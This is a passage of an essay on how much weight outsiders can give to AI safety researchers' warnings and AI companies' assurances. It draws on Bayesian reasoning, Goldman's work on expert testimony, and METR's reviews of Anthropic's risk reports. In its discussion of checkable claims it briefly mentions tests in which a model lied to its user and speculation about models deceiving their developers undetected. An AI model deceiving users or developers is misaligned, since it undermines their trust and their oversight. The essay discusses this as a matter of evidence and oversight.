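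Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a similar record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of the future up to 2026. In the LessWrong post *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that he was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. He correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes and then become agents. He incorrectly expected a large surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into ideological blocs. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

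Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. Dan Luu, a programmer who had earlier found futurists' predictions to be generally wrong, checked those of Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu points out that Meta's revenue then grew by 22 per cent in 2025.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

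Nearly all of these forecasts are about how capable AI will become. An estimate of catastrophe needs at least one more step:

chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance that it leads to catastrophe

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried expert and a sceptic both give very powerful AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The expert thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the sceptic thinks 1 per cent. Their estimates of the overall risk are therefore 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent. If rapid progress persuades both to raise the chance of arrival to 90 per cent, their estimates become 9 per cent and 0.9 per cent. Both should be more worried, but they still disagree by a factor of ten, and the expert's good record of forecasting benchmark results is not evidence about which of them is right.

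The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, but they more than quadrupled that estimate when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The lower figure therefore partly reflects their expectation that AI would progress more slowly than it has.

There is a little evidence about the second step. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They had underestimated how much AI could help a novice. But the rating measures only what a model could help someone do. How many people will try, and whether anyone will stop them, depends on the sort of political and social facts that insiders have predicted badly.

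It isn't known whether people who forecast well over a year or two can do so over decades. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on this. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and AI experts gave it 9 per cent, though only five experts answered. Even if one group turns out to be clearly more accurate, that will mostly be further evidence about how well each group forecasts AI capabilities.

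The belief that one's own work will reduce the danger is even harder to check, because it is a conditional forecast. It compares what will happen if the work is done with what will happen if it isn't, and we can observe only one of them. The blogger Scott Alexander puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

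Researchers have done poorly at predicting the success of their own work when others have checked their predictions. For example, NeurIPS authors greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. An AI safety researcher can have an excellent record of forecasting the speed of AI progress without having any record of predicting whether their own research makes people safer.

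## How far should an outsider discount their warnings and assurances?

Forecasting records are little help in judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or whether anyone's work will prevent one. Most people have to rely on what safety researchers and AI developers tell them about those questions, and both groups have motives that could distort what they say. An outsider should therefore give their word less weight than a disinterested expert's. How much less depends on how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false.

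### What the origin of a belief can show

If researchers would warn of a danger whatever the evidence, their warnings are not evidence for or against it. They are like a broken thermometer that always reads 39°C. A parent who concluded from the fault that a child was well would be committing the genetic fallacy. The sensible response in both cases is to go back to what you thought before the reading or warning, and look for other evidence.

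The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because*, by the philosopher Roger White (2010), gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. When people say "you just believe that because", they usually mean that the cause doesn't support the belief.

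Pointing out where a safety researcher's belief came from doesn't spare a critic from having to know something about the arguments for it. A critic might say, "You just believe that because you read *Superintelligence* at nineteen." If the book's arguments are good, reading it gave the researcher a reason for the belief as well as causing it, and the criticism fails. The criticism succeeds only if the researcher would have been just as convinced by an exciting book with bad arguments.

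An outsider who can follow an argument and check its premises doesn't need to trust the person who made it. They should still ask what that person left out, since people with a case to make choose which evidence to present.

Outsiders have motives too, since it is pleasant to believe that nothing terrible is about to happen. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) discusses the habit of rejecting what people say by attributing biases to them, and its title suggests that the same suspicion can apply to the person doing the rejecting. An outsider who looks for bias only in people they disagree with will end up keeping the beliefs they started with.

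### Putting a number on the discount

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger from AI is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. After hearing a piece of testimony, they should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if not)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). A safety researcher then warns of catastrophe, and would be 90 per cent likely to do so if the danger is real and 60 per cent likely if it isn't. The warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the outsider's estimate to about 7 per cent. Few researchers would give up a valuable job to issue the warning, but suppose the chance is 10 per cent if the danger is real and 2 per cent if it isn't. A resignation would then multiply the odds by five and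 raise the estimate from 5 to about 21 per cent.

We can also work out how much a motive should reduce the weight of a warning. Imagine experts who, when they follow the evidence, warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. A warning from one of them would multiply the odds by four and raise the estimate to 17 per cent. Now suppose that half of these experts would warn whatever the evidence, and an outsider can't tell which half. The chance of a warning is then:

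- if the danger is real: 50% + (half of 80%) = 90%
- if it isn't: 50% + (half of 20%) = 60%

For the first researcher, the warning now raises the estimate to only 7 per cent, so a bias that affects half the experts removes most of the value of hearing from one of them. If the bias affected nine in ten, the warning would barely change the estimate, raising it to 5.3 per cent.

The same calculation works for assurances, and for silence:

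| What the outsider learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher warns | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| The same researcher says there is no cause for alarm | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| A particular employee resigns in protest | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| That employee stays | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| A company says its AI is under control | 80% | 95% | 4% |
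| The company admits that it can't say so | 20% | 5% | 17% |

An outsider should give little weight to a statement that someone would probably make whether or not it were true, and much more to one that goes against the speaker's interests or habits. The safety community's warnings should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of the risk only slightly, but if its members stopped warning, that would be very reassuring.

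The resignation figures apply only to an employee the outsider had in mind beforehand, but usually we hear about whoever happened to resign. If each of 100 employees has a 10 per cent chance of resigning when the danger is real and a 2 per cent chance when it isn't, at least one resignation is almost certain in the first case and 87 per cent likely in the second. Learning only that somebody resigned therefore raises the estimated probability of danger from 5 per cent to just under 6. An outsider would learn much more from the number of resignations, because ten would be typical if the danger is real and two if it isn't. A single departure like Coxon's from Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the 21 per cent suggests, though the details of what he gave up still help to show that he was sincere.

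AI researchers in general give a median of about 5 per cent for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. An outsider who uses that survey figure as a starting estimate has already counted what those researchers think, and shouldn't count it again when one of them gives an interview.

### What a layperson can go on

To make these calculations, an outsider needs some idea of how reliable each speaker is. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

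Laypeople find many expert arguments hard to judge because they rest on "esoteric" premises, which only specialists can verify. But Goldman thinks a listener can still learn from a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who repeatedly has no reply. By this test, neither side of the AI debate has clearly won. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the concerned participants and the sceptics could each summarise the other's case well, and few changed their minds. Safety researchers do have an advantage over the many AI experts who have never heard of basic safety concepts. That makes them experts in Goldman's weak sense, people who know a field's evidence and opinions but aren't necessarily right about its main questions.

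Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone answers, because practice can produce that too. People who have argued about AI on forums for ten years will have a quick answer to most objections, good or bad.

Qualifications are less useful here than in medicine. Goldman points out that a qualification largely shows that established authorities agree with the person about the basics of the subject. In AI safety, most of the people who award fellowships and grants already worry about catastrophe. A doctorate in machine learning is relevant because it shows that someone understands how these systems work, but there is no qualification in predicting how a civilisation will cope with them.

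To show how interests may affect findings, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs, but a reader should still give a company-funded study more weight when its conclusion is unfavourable.

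This lesson applies to the AI safety community as well as to AI developers, who have billions of dollars at stake. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field can matter more than money, because outsiders find it harder to see. He describes a research community that needs funding and might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders. Safety organisations depend on donors who fear AI, so they could easily do this without any individual being dishonest. When both sides have an interest, Goldman thinks a layperson can use only the difference between those interests. The developers' financial interest is much larger, but the safety community's interest in being right about the danger bears more directly on what an outsider wants to know, which is how dangerous AI is.

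Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can judge today. Few people can work out when the next eclipse will be visible from their town, but anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. Insiders have earned some trust by forecasting AI's abilities fairly well. They could build a more relevant record by predicting smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as how often models will deceive their users or whether a particular safeguard will fail within a year.

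### When a hundred people are one witness

Agreement among experts is the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to misuse. In the worked example, one ordinary warning raised the estimate from 5 to 7 per cent. If ten researchers reached the same conclusion independently, and each warning multiplied the odds by 1.5, the estimate would rise to 75 per cent. But if nine of them were repeating the first, it should stay at 7 per cent.

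Goldman proves this with an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. A follower doesn't even have to be slavish for this to hold. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing either, if they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong. A second opinion adds weight only if:

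chance that the second person agrees when the first is right > chance that they agree when the first is wrong

Most members of the AI safety community are somewhere between copies of one another and independent witnesses. Suppose each new researcher is 95 per cent likely to join the existing consensus if it is right and 90 per cent likely if it is wrong. Ten warnings would then raise the estimate to about 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the researchers were copies and 75 per cent if they were independent. A letter with a hundred signatures may reflect the judgement of only a few people if the signatories learned about AI risk from the same essays and fellowships.

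David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if the followers chose their leader carefully. If a thousand people compared several experts and then deferred to the same one, their choice is some evidence that the expert is good, even if they never question him again. This could apply to researchers who read widely before they joined the safety community, but it applies less to a student whose first serious reading about AI came from a campus group set up to discuss its dangers.

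Experts who know each other can still hold independent opinions. Goldman allows that a second expert can start from the first one's reasons, look for flaws the first one missed, and agree only after finding none. An outsider deciding how much weight to give a signature on a warning about AI risk could ask the signatory which argument for that risk they think is weakest, since someone who has looked for flaws should have an answer.

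Assurances of safety have the same problem. If 5,000 employees of an AI company say its model is safe because they have all read the same internal test report, an outsider has heard about only one test. The company may also choose which test results to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look rather than for accuracy. He said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the encouraging ones, the public will read encouraging results whether or not the model is safe.

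### Claims that don't depend on trust

Outsiders should discount only the parts of a claim that they have to take on trust. Other researchers can check the claim "This model lied to its user in our test" if they have the model and the test. The claim "A future model will do the same to its developers and get away with it" depends much more on judgement. An outsider can accept the experiment in full while heavily discounting the researchers' interpretation of it. Some critics of research on scheming do roughly this when they accept that a model behaved strangely but doubt that it was pursuing a secret goal.

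Others can't always check a published experiment. In Navaie's pilot, only one of ten alignment papers met the standard for transparency and disclosure. The three papers on attacking models to expose their faults and the one on robustness all reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the other six did. The sample is tiny, but readers can apply the same checks to any paper by asking whether its code and data are available and whether anyone tried to make the result fail.

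Claims about unreleased models are the hardest to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to sustain. Two careful people could therefore disagree just because one works at Anthropic. The outsider can't fix this by reasoning better, and needs someone trustworthy to look at the private data.

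### New rules, disclosure and paid critics

The public has some trust in scientists in most fields before anyone examines their individual work. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's best interests. It argues that peer review, qualifications and years of training help earn this trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of it when they built their own faster system. The survey was about scientists in general, so it doesn't show how far people trust AI companies or AI experts, and neither group should assume it has the same trust.

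Navaie's 2026 proposal sets out eight principles for safety research that are meant to earn such trust. Among other things, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report results that went against them, disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. They would also publish critics' reports alongside the original paper and keep a running list of what they don't know.

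Hostile replication, in which a team tries to break a result, would help an outsider most. The team will usually succeed if the result is wrong, so its failure is some evidence that the result is right. But Navaie has tested only whether people can apply the code. In a trial on eight papers, scorers agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody has shown that following the code makes findings more accurate. Navaie also recognises that a laboratory that adopted the code on its own could fall behind its rivals, so journals, funders or regulators would probably have to require it.

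Disclosing interests is easier, and it works best for financial ones. Readers can easily understand that a researcher owns shares in Anthropic or depends on a grant from Coefficient Giving, but it is harder for the researcher to disclose that all their friends would be disappointed if they changed their mind. Disclosure also identifies a motive without showing how strongly it affects anyone. In the worked example, readers would learn that some experts might warn regardless, but not whether half of them would or one in ten.

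Paying critics could help with both problems. Navaie suggests contests to break results, rewards for replication, and career credit for people who find flaws. A bounty gives someone outside the community a reason to read hundreds of pages, but an unclaimed bounty is informative only if capable people have tried to claim it. Suppose a safety claim has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If critics would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time, an unclaimed bounty raises the chance that the claim is sound to 77 per cent, but only to 53 per cent if they would find it 10 per cent of the time.

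Paid critics also have a motive to find fault. This matters much less if the bounty is for flaws that others can confirm, such as a mistake in the code or an experiment that gives a different result when repeated. A critic paid to write a sceptical essay would be no more trustworthy than an advocate paid to write an alarming one. Donors who already fear AI would probably have to fund many of the bounties, so someone without a stake in the answer should choose the judges. AI companies could offer the same bounties for flaws in their assurances.

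### METR inside Anthropic

Bounties can't help when critics aren't allowed to see the evidence. An outsider then needs an evaluator who has access to it. In 2026, for example, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about its own risks.

METR (2026) was willing to disagree with Anthropic, judging in May that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

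In August, Anthropic published another risk report, which stated that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and internal systems (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026) and that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

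Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. Anyone who thinks AI companies exaggerate their models' power for publicity would have expected the opposite error, since a company that wanted to boast would have rounded 1.97 up. The error fits better with a wish to play down how close Anthropic was to an early warning threshold in its own safety policy, though honest uncertainty could also explain it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. That agreement carries some weight because METR had shown that it would say so when it disagreed.

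METR published a broader study on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. This measure differs from the August figure, which compared research with and without AI's help. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

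The public evidence for this is suggestive but not decisive. On Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The tests may also be poor measures of wider abilities. A short news report can't include all these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and most readers will probably remember the "twice".

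METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its conclusions largely on evidence METR couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. That is a good reason, especially for anyone who fears a race. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and a reader of the public version can't tell which motive was behind the redactions.

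METR could, however, tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including estimates of how fast algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. These terms were better than those of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

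An outsider therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but METR has interests of its own. It took no payment for the November study apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It also belongs to a community that worries about runaway AI progress, so it has a motive to find evidence of it. According to Mowshowitz, though, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so at least they weren't confirming what they already believed.

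Anthropic also kept control of what METR could examine. Partway through, according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so we can't infer that the answer was bad. But an evaluator who can look only where the company allows has less power to investigate than a financial auditor or an aviation inspector. Outsiders who want to know whether Anthropic's spending matches its warnings still have to take the company's word for it.

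Navaie's code suggests that researchers who must withhold evidence should list what is missing, justify each omission, explain how qualified people could get access, and state when they will reconsider. METR's list and Anthropic's explanation partly meet the first two requirements. A fixed release date would help with the last, since details that could help a competitor today will probably be out of date in two years. For access, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Members of Congress would have political motives, but their access wouldn't depend on Anthropic's permission, and they could hire technical experts who had never worked with either organisation.
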